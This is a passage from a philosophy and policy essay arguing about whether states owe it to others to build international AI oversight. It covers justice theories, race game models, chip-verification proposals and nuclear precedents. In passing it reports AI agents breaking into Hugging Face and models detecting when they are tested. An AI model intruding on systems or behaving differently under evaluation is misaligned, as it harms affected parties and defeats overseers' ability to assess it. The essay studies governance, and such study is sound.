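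Kleingeld (2004) offers a better explanation in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*. In Kant's view, even a despotic state improves the legal condition of individuals leaving the state of nature, because they had no law before. But states already have laws. If the strongest state could force the rest into a union, it could impose its own laws and destroy rights that citizens of weaker states enjoyed.

According to Kleingeld, that danger isn't Kant's main reason. If it were, he would have to let a group of free republics force despotic states to join whenever this made people freer. He doesn't allow this, because he thinks a people should decide for itself whether to join and on what terms. The people of a dictatorship may want to be rid of their dictator without wanting to live under their liberators' idea of justice.

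On this reading, states have a duty to join a peaceful league, but nobody has a right to force them to. Kant's ideal is still a federation with coercive powers, and the league is a way of approaching it. He would therefore support states that built the regime by agreement and gave it power over themselves. He would be much less comfortable with a plan to isolate a country until it joined.

### Does justice require AI oversight?

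The claim that the regime would be useful is not enough to establish premise (4). A single worldwide railway gauge would also be useful, but its absence is not an injustice to passengers who have to change trains at a border.

One reason to think the lack of AI oversight is unjust is that some people impose serious risks on others who have no say. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company alone had chosen the safeguards. Americans can at least vote out a US government that regulates such companies badly, but Kenyans can't. Maltais (2008), in *Global Warming and Our Natural Duties of Justice*, makes the same complaint about climate change. He argues that a country can't justify refusing to cooperate by saying that its citizens voted for it, because the decision wasn't theirs alone to make.

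People impose risks across borders all the time. A new strain of influenza can start on any farm, and an aircraft can crash in a country whose citizens had no part in certifying it. If every such risk gave foreigners a right to a say, governments could hardly decide anything. Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, suggests a threshold: a people's freedom to run its own affairs doesn't extend to actions that threaten other people's ability to stay in the places where they have built their lives, to live under minimally just institutions, or to govern themselves. She thinks rich countries' high emissions cross it because those emissions may make some island states uninhabitable.

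A permanent loss of control over AI would clearly cross that threshold too. It is much less clear whether training a particular model threatens such a loss, and developers would deny that it does. The complaint is strongest where developers warn of catastrophe but continue their work, since they can hardly claim that the risk is too small to discuss.

The right to life gives states another reason to help build an oversight regime. Governments must protect their people from serious dangers, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law requires them to regulate AI even without scientific consensus about the threat. As a moral claim, though, the right to life doesn't directly imply a duty to create an international body. A government that hosts AI developers could protect people by regulating those developers at home, but domestic regulation would do little to protect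 people in a country with no developers from a model trained in California.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) that people can have a right to a technology when it is the only way, or sometimes just the best feasible way, to secure their basic rights. If the same is true of institutions, the right to life supports the regime only if nothing else would protect people as well. A strict agreement between Washington and Beijing might be enough. But it would not address the objection of Kenyans who have no say, so the two grounds can favour different institutions.

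The claims of future people are harder to establish. Decisions made now affect who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who live in a damaged future may owe their existence to the decisions that damaged it. It is then hard to say that those decisions made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Human extinction raises a further difficulty, because it would leave no future people to have claims.

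Maltais avoids most of this by assuming only that the present generation owes future people some consideration. If it refuses to build any institution through which it could limit climate change, it has in effect ignored them, whatever it says about its concern. The same point applies to AI, where some mistakes may be irreversible. But Maltais's argument relies more on duties to future people than a case for AI oversight does, since he thinks nearly all the benefits of cutting emissions go to them, while an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today.

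### Does justice begin only inside institutions?

Even if these grounds give people a serious moral claim to protection, some philosophers would deny that it is a claim of justice. Thomas Nagel argued in 2005 that the full demands of justice, such as equal citizenship and equality of opportunity, arise only among people who live under a common authority with the power to enforce its laws. On his view, outsiders are owed a humanitarian minimum, such as help against starvation. Without a world authority, he thinks, the wish for global justice remains "a pure aspiration for justice that has no practical expression", apart from a willingness to support just institutions if they become possible.

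Rawls reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Law of Peoples*, his later book on international justice. He gives great weight to the political independence of peoples, including some non-liberal peoples that respect basic human rights. Peoples may choose to give powers to an international body, but justice doesn't oblige them to.

If Nagel is right, (4) fails for much the same reason that (3) seemed to. Justice would apply only once states had built the regime, so it would have no bearing on whether they should build it.

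Maltais replies that this is inconsistent with what Nagel and Rawls believe about the state. Both think that citizens owe support to a just state that they never chose to join. Part of the reason must be that other people need the state for their security and other essential goods, because consent and the benefits each citizen receives can't fully explain the duty. But people can also need an institution that doesn't exist. If their need creates a duty to support an existing institution, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also create a duty to build a missing one. People can make institutions, so it is clear what to do when none exists.

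His objection to *The Law of Peoples* is that Rawls justifies political power within a society by what people owe each other as equals, but internationally relies on what existing peoples with different political cultures could accept. A liberal who thinks that all individuals matter equally needs a further reason to let the independence of peoples override their members' need for protection.

Maltais's reply applies to global warming only if people can't secure an essential good without an institution that has power over states. He argues that voluntary agreements would not cut emissions fast enough, and that states need common policies with a reliable way of enforcing them. He therefore thinks that a country may stay out of the World Trade Organization without failing in its duty to anyone, but that a country that stays out of such a climate arrangement wrongs the people who need its cooperation.

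### From global warming to AI

The central part of this reply also applies to AI. If people everywhere need protection that their own governments can't give them, the lack of a world authority is a reason to create one. Nagel might still call the resulting duty humanitarian rather than a duty of justice, but this distinction may matter less than it seems for what states must do. Anyone who accepts a duty to help strangers facing starvation should find it hard to deny a duty to help prevent their deaths in an engineered pandemic, at least when helping requires little. The distinction matters more when the duty is demanding or when others want to enforce it.

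The comparison is weaker when it comes to the facts. Maltais could rely on an international scientific panel's account of the danger and of how quickly emissions had to fall. People disagreed about how much they owed future generations, and he argued that this was a reason to build an institution in which they could decide. With AI, governments also disagree about whether there is a catastrophe to prevent.

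Disagreement between governments about the risk from AI doesn't always affect what they should do. Suppose one government puts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill everyone at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. In a country of 50 million, the expected deaths would be 5 million on the first estimate and 50,000 on the second. If the regime removed a tenth of the risk, it would save an expected 500,000 or 5,000 lives. Both governments could reasonably pay for inspectors, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100. A government that put the chance at one in a billion would expect to save almost nobody, and it would need evidence before it accepted any significant burden.

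Disagreement about the facts is therefore a better reason to set up testing, access for inspectors and incident reporting than to impose strict limits on development. The first three would help governments find out who is right, and they cost fairly little. Strict limits cost far more and are hard to justify to a government that honestly thinks the danger is imaginary. Maltais's reply supports a duty to create a body that can investigate and can set limits if the evidence calls for them, but it gives less support to any particular limit today.

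There is also less agreement about what would work for AI than for climate change. Economists could recommend a price on emissions, and governments can estimate how much carbon a country emits. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, and tests can be unreliable because some models can detect when they are being tested. States can have a duty to help work out how to build an effective regime, but not to build one before anyone knows how.

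Responsibility is also distributed differently for AI than for climate change. Maltais describes humanity as threatening its own environment together, and nearly every country emits some carbon. Most countries have never trained a frontier model, so they can expect the states that host developers to carry most of the burden. But a duty that rests on other people's need still applies to them, just as a walker must still help the injured woman if somebody else knocked her over.

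Maltais admits that his forecast might be wrong and that weaker agreements might be enough. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and relies mainly on public pressure. According to figures Stilz cites, countries' pledges for 2030 would lead to about 2.5°C of warming by 2100, and their actual policies to 2.7°C, against an agreed goal of well below 2°C. Voluntary AI commitments use similar methods, and if an AI agreement fell similarly short, there might not be decades to correct it.

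### Why this institution and not another?

A state that accepts (5) could still ask why it should work on AI, since the world also lacks strong institutions for preventing pandemics and limiting climate change. But if each state may choose which institution to support, the duty might achieve nothing. Suppose ten states can each contribute to one institution, for AI, health or climate, and each institution needs six contributors. If four states choose AI, three choose health and three choose climate, all three institutions fail even though every state has tried to do its duty.

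Belić (2018), in *On the State's Duty to Create a Just World Order*, argues that people can often coordinate without an authority to tell them what to do. Drivers can all keep to the left because each expects the others to, even if no law requires it. Philosophers call such a pattern a convention. An authority is the usual answer to this problem, but states can't rely on one because its absence is what they are supposed to remedy. Belić argues that states have conventions too, above all customary international law, and that the practices which stand out as ways of meeting the demands of justice determine what each state must do. When states fail to coordinate around these practices, they violate their duty, and they can't excuse themselves by saying that this is how states behave.

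This answer is helpful in general, but it may not favour AI. Countries have cooperated on health and climate for decades and have fairly settled expectations of one another. On AI they have a new UN panel, a network of testing institutes and several non-binding declarations. A government looking for the most established practice could reasonably choose health.

But a country can help build the regime and still pay for vaccines, because at this stage the work requires little from most states beyond officials' time, some money and a serious effort to negotiate. The objection has more force for a poor country with a handful of diplomats, but very little for the United States or China. Giving generously to a hospital doesn't entitle a factory owner to keep poisoning a river, and a state whose companies endanger people abroad is in a similar position.

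### Who may tell a people what to build?

International limits on AI would take some decisions away from national voters. Stilz regards this as a real loss. She argues that people have an interest in not living under "alien coercion", meaning force that has no connection with their own judgements. She voted for John Kerry in the 2004 US presidential election but accepted George W. Bush's victory because she accepted the procedure that produced it. If a foreign army had installed Bush, the same policies would have been an imposition.

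Stilz nevertheless thinks that self-determination supports international authority. A people's freedom, like a person's, ends where it would destroy another's. Peoples will disagree in good faith about where that limit lies. If the most powerful state decided, the rest would be its subjects. Peoples can remain equals only by creating a common institution to decide, so she concludes that states, like individuals, have a duty to leave the state of nature. She gives four conditions that would together make a climate authority legitimate, and they can be adapted to AI fairly easily.

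| Stilz's condition for a climate authority | What it could mean for AI |
|---|---|
| It enforces only cooperation that peoples need in order to live as self-governing equals | Limits on systems that endanger people abroad |
| Its rules are at least minimally just | No permanent exclusion of poorer countries from the technology |
| A qualified majority of representatives of the world's peoples authorises it | No rules made by the United States and China alone |
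| It leaves peoples room to follow their own priorities | National decisions about AI in schools, courts and hospitals |

The third condition rules out letting a few great powers write the rules and penalise everyone who ignores them, an approach that some climate scholars expect and many governments might welcome. Stilz thinks that the excluded countries could object even if the rules worked, just as citizens can object to a competent dictator. Other countries would have little reason to object if the United States and China agreed to restrain only their own companies, but a country such as South Korea could object if the two imposed the same limits on it.

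Stilz distinguishes reasonable from unreasonable refusals, so she doesn't require every state to agree. A poor country may reasonably insist on burning coal if it has no other source of energy, but not if others offer to help it build a cleaner one. By the same reasoning, a country could reasonably refuse AI limits that would keep it permanently dependent on American models, but it would lose this excuse if the regime guaranteed it access. Her example of an unreasonable refusal is the American position at the 1992 climate talks, that "the American way of life is not up for negotiation", which doesn't even acknowledge the costs to others.

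Many refusals to join an AI regime would be harder to classify as reasonable or unreasonable. A government might acknowledge that a catastrophe would be terrible for everyone but deny that one is likely. Stilz would allow trade sanctions against a state only after a public process had shown that its objections were unreasonable, and it is difficult to see how such a process could reach a verdict while experts disagree. She also rules out direct interference inside the state's territory, so the regime could impose tariffs but could not send inspectors into a data centre without the government's permission. Kant is stricter and gives states no right to force others into a union at all, so neither view would let the regime inspect an unwilling superpower.

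### When a regime would be worse than none

A body that decided who could train the most capable models would have a lot of power, and the strongest states might use the body to hold back their rivals. A weaker body might do harm by certifying models that its inspectors didn't understand and falsely reassuring governments.

The simplest reply is that nobody has a duty to build such a body. Rawls's duty covers only institutions that are just, or as just as people can reasonably expect in the circumstances. Stilz likewise thinks states may refuse an authority that clearly fails to protect the freedom of those it governs. Waldron's discussion also suggests that a coalition can't bind the whole world just by announcing fair rules. Rebels can write excellent laws and declare that they apply to everyone in the country, but it doesn't follow that everyone must obey them.

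This reply is correct, but it doesn't remove the danger, because states have to decide before they know how the regime will turn out. They can lower the risk through its design. In Kleingeld's explanation of Kant, the worry is that a union will destroy protections its members already have. This suggests setting minimum standards as one precaution, so that the European Union could keep any stricter rules of its own. Under a single standard for everyone, a lax compromise could leave Europeans worse protected than before.

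A right to leave is a more difficult case. It protects members against a regime that becomes oppressive, but it also lets a state leave as soon as the limits become burdensome. A long notice period would partly protect against both. Governments that share a duty to build the regime could disagree about this for years in good faith. A government that votes against a draft because it would give two superpowers control over everyone else may be complying with (5), if it is willing to say what it would accept instead.

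## Would enough states cooperate?

A government that votes against a draft treaty may want a fairer regime, fear that others will cheat, or hope that others will restrain their AI developers while it does not. Its reason matters for premise (6), the claim that enough other states would do their part, because inspectors can do a lot to reduce the fear of cheating but much less about a state that would want to race ahead even if everyone else stopped.

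### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, lead in AI, and each must decide whether to limit frontier AI or race ahead. In these tables, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, state A does better by racing whatever state B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B limits its AI, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both limited their AI. People who think AI limits are hopeless usually have this game in mind, because they expect that any state that stops racing will give its rival the lead.

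| Stag hunt | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone. In the AI version, each state likes mutual limits best, perhaps because it fears a catastrophe more than it wants the lead. But it races if it expects the other to race, since limiting alone is its worst outcome. Mutual limits and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. With these payoffs, a state should limit if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

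| Chicken | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but both die if neither does. Applied to AI, this means that an unrestrained race is so dangerous that A would rather limit alone than take part in it. A would still prefer B to give way, so each state has a reason to convince the other that it will never stop, for example by staking its economy on new data centres. (The holdouts in the ten-state example were in a similar position.)

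The effect of a duty to help build the regime depends on which game states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance is not enough, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. (6) is then false unless something changes the payoffs. If an international body imposed a penalty worth 2 on any state that raced, limiting would become the better choice whatever the rival did. The most important part of the regime would therefore be the body that penalizes breaches. States would still have to pay for that body and accept its power over them, and each might be tempted to leave this to others too.

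In a stag hunt, each state does best by cooperating as long as the others do too, so the duty requires little beyond what is already in each state's interest. The states lack only assurance that the others will cooperate, which inspections, published test results and conditional promises can provide. A contribution that reassures other states is valuable even before any limits on AI exist.

If the situation is a game of chicken, one state may well hold back even without an agreement. But if state B limits its AI developers because state A has made clear that it won't limit its own, A benefits from the added safety while B alone bears the burden, which is ordinary free-riding. The duty would be to settle in advance who bears which burden.

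### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers which of these games describes the United States and China. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically important thinking) could serve both countries' interests. Two of its seven authors are at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but the paper sets out its mathematics in full, so readers can check which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

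Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, a catastrophe ruins both states with probability *q*, which the paper sets at 15%. If a state that paused wins, there is no catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs each state *K*. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, and *K* is the gap between losing and catastrophe divided by the gap between winning and losing.

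If both states race or both pause, a state wins with probability *p*, which depends on its lead in capability. If only one races, it multiplies its odds of winning by e^(*q*/*σ*). The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one of the two states always wins, so *σ* in effect measures how much luck affects which one. With *σ* at 0.1, racing against an equally capable rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

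Two thresholds follow. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*K* ≥ (*W*/*q*) × (1 − e^(−*q*/*σ*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*K* ≥ ((1 − *q*)*W*/*q*) × (e^(*q*/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *p*) − 1.

For equal rivals, when *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The expected payoffs show why the game changes between these thresholds.

| Cost of catastrophe (*K*) | Both pause | State races, rival pauses | State pauses, rival races | Both race | Result |
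|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Each pauses whatever the rival does |

When *K* is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82% chance of winning, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 on average. Racing is therefore worth 0.57 on average, more than the 0.50 the state would get by pausing. When *K* is 4, each win is worth 0.25 on average, and a state does better by racing only if its rival races too.

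In the model, at a *K* of 2, just inside the stag hunt range, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. At a *K* of 4, 31% is enough. States that fear catastrophe more therefore want limits more and need less trust in each other.

Roussel and colleagues also find a pattern they call "Subversion". If one state is far ahead, it may pause whatever its rival does, while the trailing state races because it sees the pause as its only chance to win. For a leader with an 88% chance of winning, this happens when *K* is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

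The thresholds move a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Change to the case of equal rivals | Pauses if the rival pauses, from *K* = | Pauses even if the rival races, from *K* = |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the value of winning (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Luck matters more (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
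| One state has a 73% chance: the leader | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| One state has a 73% chance: the trailing state | 2.8 | 13.4 |

In the row for a 30% risk, a more dangerous race surprisingly makes a state less willing to pause alone, because the model ties speed to danger. A state that accepts twice the risk also moves much faster, so a state that pauses alone is almost certain to lose and does little to prevent the catastrophe. In reality, some safety measures and some reckless shortcuts barely change how fast developers move.

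*K* depends on what a government cares about, so no measurement can settle it. A government that thinks of the catastrophe as human extinction might put *K* far above 9. A government that considers defeat by its rival nearly as bad as extinction would put *K* close to 0, and would race even if it fully accepted the 15% risk.

### When would the likely winner join?

The moratorium model assumes that each state keeps to its choice. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a way to stop states from cheating later, using AI chips with an extra processor that can prove to outsiders certain facts about what the chip has computed. States could use these proofs to check on one another and retaliate if one stopped complying. Alternatively, the chips could enforce rules directly by blocking forbidden computations, and nobody could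 change the rules without the other members' signatures.

In their model, two states that keep to an agreement each get 1. If either breaks it, the other does too and they race. The winner gets *V*, the loser gets nothing, and with probability *d* a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *w*. Neither has a reason to break it as long as

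*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1.

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as *w* is below 74%, so a state would need odds of about three to one before cheating looked worthwhile. If *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*V*, which here is a third, no head start is large enough to make cheating pay. (The paper prints this second threshold as 1/*V*, which doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

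Fast detection keeps *w* close to 50%, because the other side can respond before the cheat builds a lead. Aarne and Petrie therefore think checking is probably more stable than chips that enforce the rules themselves. A state that found a way around the enforcement could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. But if an agreement based on checking collapsed, both states would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race.

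The same inequality applies to a state deciding whether to join. Aarne and Petrie write that even a state with an 80% chance of winning might join, given plausible values. It would not join under the values in their main example, where winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.9, because staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, more than the 1 that the agreement offers. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

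The underdog could also make the leading state a better offer. It expects only 0.27 from the race and 1 from the agreement, so it would still come out ahead after giving up something worth 0.08 to its rival. This makes the case for side payments, such as market access or a larger share of inspectors' posts, quite strong. However, a leading state could also extract such payments by threatening to stay out.

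In Roussel and colleagues' model, the trailing state would be harder to persuade, because a pause preserves the leader's chance of winning later, while in Aarne and Petrie's model it would be the leader, because the agreement replaces its likely victory with a permanent balance. Both can be right, since a temporary safety pause would suit whichever state is ahead when it starts and lasting limits would suit whichever is behind.

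### What the models can't settle

Both papers take their risk figures largely from the same 2023 survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers. The median researcher gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10% because they consider a world without cooperation and also count disasters short of extinction, such as a war between great powers. Roussel and colleagues choose 15% because between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The two results therefore support each other less than two independent estimates would.

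The value of winning, *V*, is even less certain. Aarne and Petrie say it might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has. They use 1.5 as a compromise. If *V* were 4, then even with instant detection a state would keep to the agreement only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 50%.

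They also admit that a state would probably rather lose to other humans than die. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, the highest stable value of *w* would fall from 74% to 65%.

Governments' beliefs matter more here than researchers' beliefs. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so political concern can also fall. Both models treat each country as a single player, although a president facing an election in two years may care little about a danger ten years away.

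Still, the papers refute the common argument that rivalry alone will make every state race. Restraint can be in a government's interest if it sees the danger as large and can check what its rival is doing. The papers don't show that Washington or Beijing sees things this way.

### Willing to cooperate, but on what?

Even if both governments did want limits, they could still fail to agree on which ones. Roussel and colleagues describe two friends who like different coffee shops, although each would rather be with the other than alone at a favourite. Neither friend is selfish or untrustworthy, but they may still spend the afternoon arguing about where to go.

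*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes three institutions that would reward different states. The first is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards, inspects facilities and promotes peaceful uses. The second is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The third is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and Western companies would train frontier models together.

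| | International AI Agency | Secure Chips Agreement | US-led partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most | States without frontier developers, through inspection and shared benefits | Chip-producing states, and importers that comply | The United States and allies that share costs and access |
| Who gains least | A leading state that prefers to regulate at home | Importers without AI regulation, and China if it stays outside | China and other states outside the alliance |
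| Whose cooperation it needs | Any state that hosts frontier developers | The few states that control chip production | The United States, allies with chips, talent or energy, and the main companies |
| Main objection | Inspections could expose trade secrets | It divides states into those allowed the technology and those denied it | A few countries would decide for everyone |

How many states are "enough" depends on the institution. A chip agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the supply chain. Belfield reports that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a country couldn't evade the agreement for long by stockpiling them.

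This makes cooperation easier to achieve but harder to justify. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call the chip agreement unfair and arrogant, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. However, the agreement would let China regain access to chips by complying, which a simple export ban doesn't.

Belfield expects the agency to begin among American allies without China because of hostility between the United States and China, the export controls and fears of espionage. China's absence would be a serious loss, because in a stag hunt the United States most needs assurance about China, and an agency that inspects only allies such as Britain and Japan can't provide it.

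The partnership could make the problem worse. Belfield ranks it above both a company's project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, though last for feasibility. The ranking covers only Western projects. The Chinese government would probably see a joint American, Japanese and Taiwanese effort to build the world's most powerful AI as a race against it, and might speed up in response. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) warned against using safety concerns as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

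### Fair terms

States can disagree about the regime for reasons other than self-interest. Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, think that how people create and run AI governance matters as well as its results. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they object that people often treat good governance as whatever produces good outcomes, and so overlook whether it is politically legitimate. On their view, as on Stilz's, states left out of a chip agreement could reasonably complain even if it made them safer.

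Erman and Furendal (2022), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, assume that global AI governance should be at least minimally democratic and fair, and set three conditions for any account of what this means. The account should consider democratic values, political bodies and decision-making together. It should treat the distribution of AI's benefits and burdens as part of fairness, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. It should also place governance in a range of basic institutions instead of confining it to the technology.

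These conditions are for a theory, so they don't pick out one of the three institutions. But the US-led partnership would struggle to meet them, because most of the people it affected would have no part in its decisions. The agency does better if it shares benefits and gives poorer states real votes. Even then, an agency for AI alone could not decide how countries tax AI companies or support workers who lose their jobs, and the third condition seems to require that somebody does.

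Fair terms support (6) by giving more states a reason to join and fewer an excuse to refuse. But they also weaken it, because they require the leading states to share power with countries that have no frontier companies, and the leading states may decide that this is too much to give up. A government that supports only perfectly democratic oversight could end up with none. The word "minimally" therefore matters in Erman and Furendal's assumption, though people will disagree about how little is enough.

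### The Baruch Plan

States have already tried once to put a dangerous new technology under international control before most of them had it. Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, recounts that the first resolution of the UN General Assembly, in January 1946, created a commission to find a way to eliminate nuclear weapons while letting all countries benefit from nuclear energy. Five months later the United States, with British and Canadian support, proposed an international organisation with exclusive control of atomic power, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the proposal, known as the Baruch Plan. By 1953 both the Soviet Union and Britain had tested nuclear bombs.

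The failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan shows that a shared danger does not guarantee an agreement, even when everyone knows, as they did then, that the technology can destroy a city. It also shows that a plan from the leading state can look one-sided to its rival. The United States would have kept its bombs until the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union would have had to open itself to inspection and give up building its own.

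It is much harder to say which game the two countries were playing. The Soviet government may have wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. It may have been willing to give up the bomb if it could trust the Americans, as in a stag hunt. Or it may have wanted a different agreement, in which the Americans disarmed first. A refusal is consistent with all three, which is a good reason not to infer too much from the American and Chinese refusals to sign the 2026 declarations.

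Agreement was still possible after this failure. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a more modest plan to help countries with nuclear technology if they gave up seeking weapons. The IAEA followed in 1957. According to Belfield, its early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came in the early 1970s. The agency now has 178 members. This history suggests that states may accept a limited AI oversight body that offers them benefits, even after refusing a powerful one.

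The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. Between the failed plan and working inspections, the superpowers built thousands of nuclear weapons, and the later regime limited their spread but did not eliminate them. AI companies release new models every few months, so if an AI agency took 25 years to develop effective inspections, the inspections would come far too late to control the systems its founders were worried about.

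### The sceptics and the evidence of 2026

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that AI may one day need global oversight but writes that "there is currently no path to achieving it". He cites the conflict between the United States and China and the weakening of international institutions. He also doubts that anyone could enforce global limits without monitoring every use of AI, and such monitoring would conflict with each country's right to decide how to use the technology.

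Ball's alternative starts within a single country, where the government would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers every year. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developers behaved recklessly. If a private body were negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose this protection. Ball thinks other countries could copy a system that works, and that private bodies operate across borders more easily than governments do.

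The worry about surveillance is a good objection to a regime that tries to control all uses of AI. It is a weaker objection to limits on frontier development, which needs enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. Ball himself recommends concentrating on these companies because regulators can keep track of them.

A more basic problem with substituting the private system for the regime is that its main reward, protection from American lawsuits, means little to a Chinese developer with few American customers. The private system also gives people in other countries no say. Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that technology companies may make governance more transparent and accountable but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. This objection applies only partly to Ball's private bodies, which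 would be independent of the companies and answerable to a government, though only one.

Ball's forecast is separate from his proposal, and events since March 2026 provide a test of similar forecasts. That month, Chatham House warned in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. Chatham House has described cooperation on AI as "near impossible" and given reasons that differ by country. The United States sees nothing to gain from limiting its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Middle powers worry about losing access to frontier technology, and many poorer countries want that access more than they want rules.

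The prediction about middle powers and poorer countries has proved the least accurate, since Canada, Kenya and many others signed the September call. By October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) was reporting that middle powers increasingly saw the need to cooperate. Signing required almost nothing of these governments, but fear of losing access evidently hasn't kept them from publicly asking for oversight.

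The prediction about the two leading states has held up much better, since neither signed. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but needs the United States and China on board. The mood had clearly become more hopeful since March, but getting those two states on board was still the obstacle.

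A crisis might remove that obstacle, but one serious incident evidently isn't enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, governments issued declarations but accepted no binding limits. A larger disaster might persuade them to accept some, or it might equally lead each state to seize control of its own companies and race harder. In the models, a crisis helps only if it makes governments fear the technology more than they fear each other.

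China's objection to inspections may be easier to meet than the American one. Chips that can prove what they have computed without exposing the model would address much of the worry about secrets, if both countries trusted the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each build part of the security hardware, so that neither had to rely on the other's work. But such chips would not persuade a government that sees no reason to bind its own companies. To accept limits, the American government would have to judge the danger differently or receive an offer good enough to make them worthwhile anyway.

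So (6) is more plausible for some parts of the regime than for others. Enough states could probably cooperate on testing methods, incident reporting and shared research, because these become more useful as more states join and don't need every leading state from the start. Binding limits on frontier development need both the United States and China, and as of the end of 2026 neither has shown that it would accept them. But no government has yet offered them an agreement in which each could check that the other was keeping the limits, so neither has had to say whether it would accept one.

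## What a state owes when others hold back

Norway has called for an international institution to oversee frontier AI, but it can't make the United States or China join one. If they stay out, Norway might owe its ordinary share of the work, a larger share to make up for them, or nothing.

The ordinary share is the fair share, which was £100 for each household on the lane. *Fairness and Fair Shares* (2011) discusses the philosopher Liam Murphy's similar idea that a person's fair share of doing good is the amount they would have to do if everyone did as much as they could. The ten households could divide their bill equally because they were alike, but states differ in what they would gain from the regime, what they can afford and how much of the danger they create.

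### Three ways to divide the cost

Philosophers have compared these grounds mainly in debates about global poverty. Barry and Lawford-Smith's *Introduction* to a collection on global justice lists several reasons why rich countries might owe something to the world's poor. They may be able to help, they may have contributed to the poverty, or they may benefit from the injustice behind it. These reasons can conflict, since a country is sometimes best able to help people it has never harmed.

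Suppose the regime costs 100 and three states share the cost. The first hosts the leading AI developers. The second is rich and hosts none, but its factories make some of the equipment used to produce the developers' chips. The third is poor. Their shares might look like this, with invented numbers.

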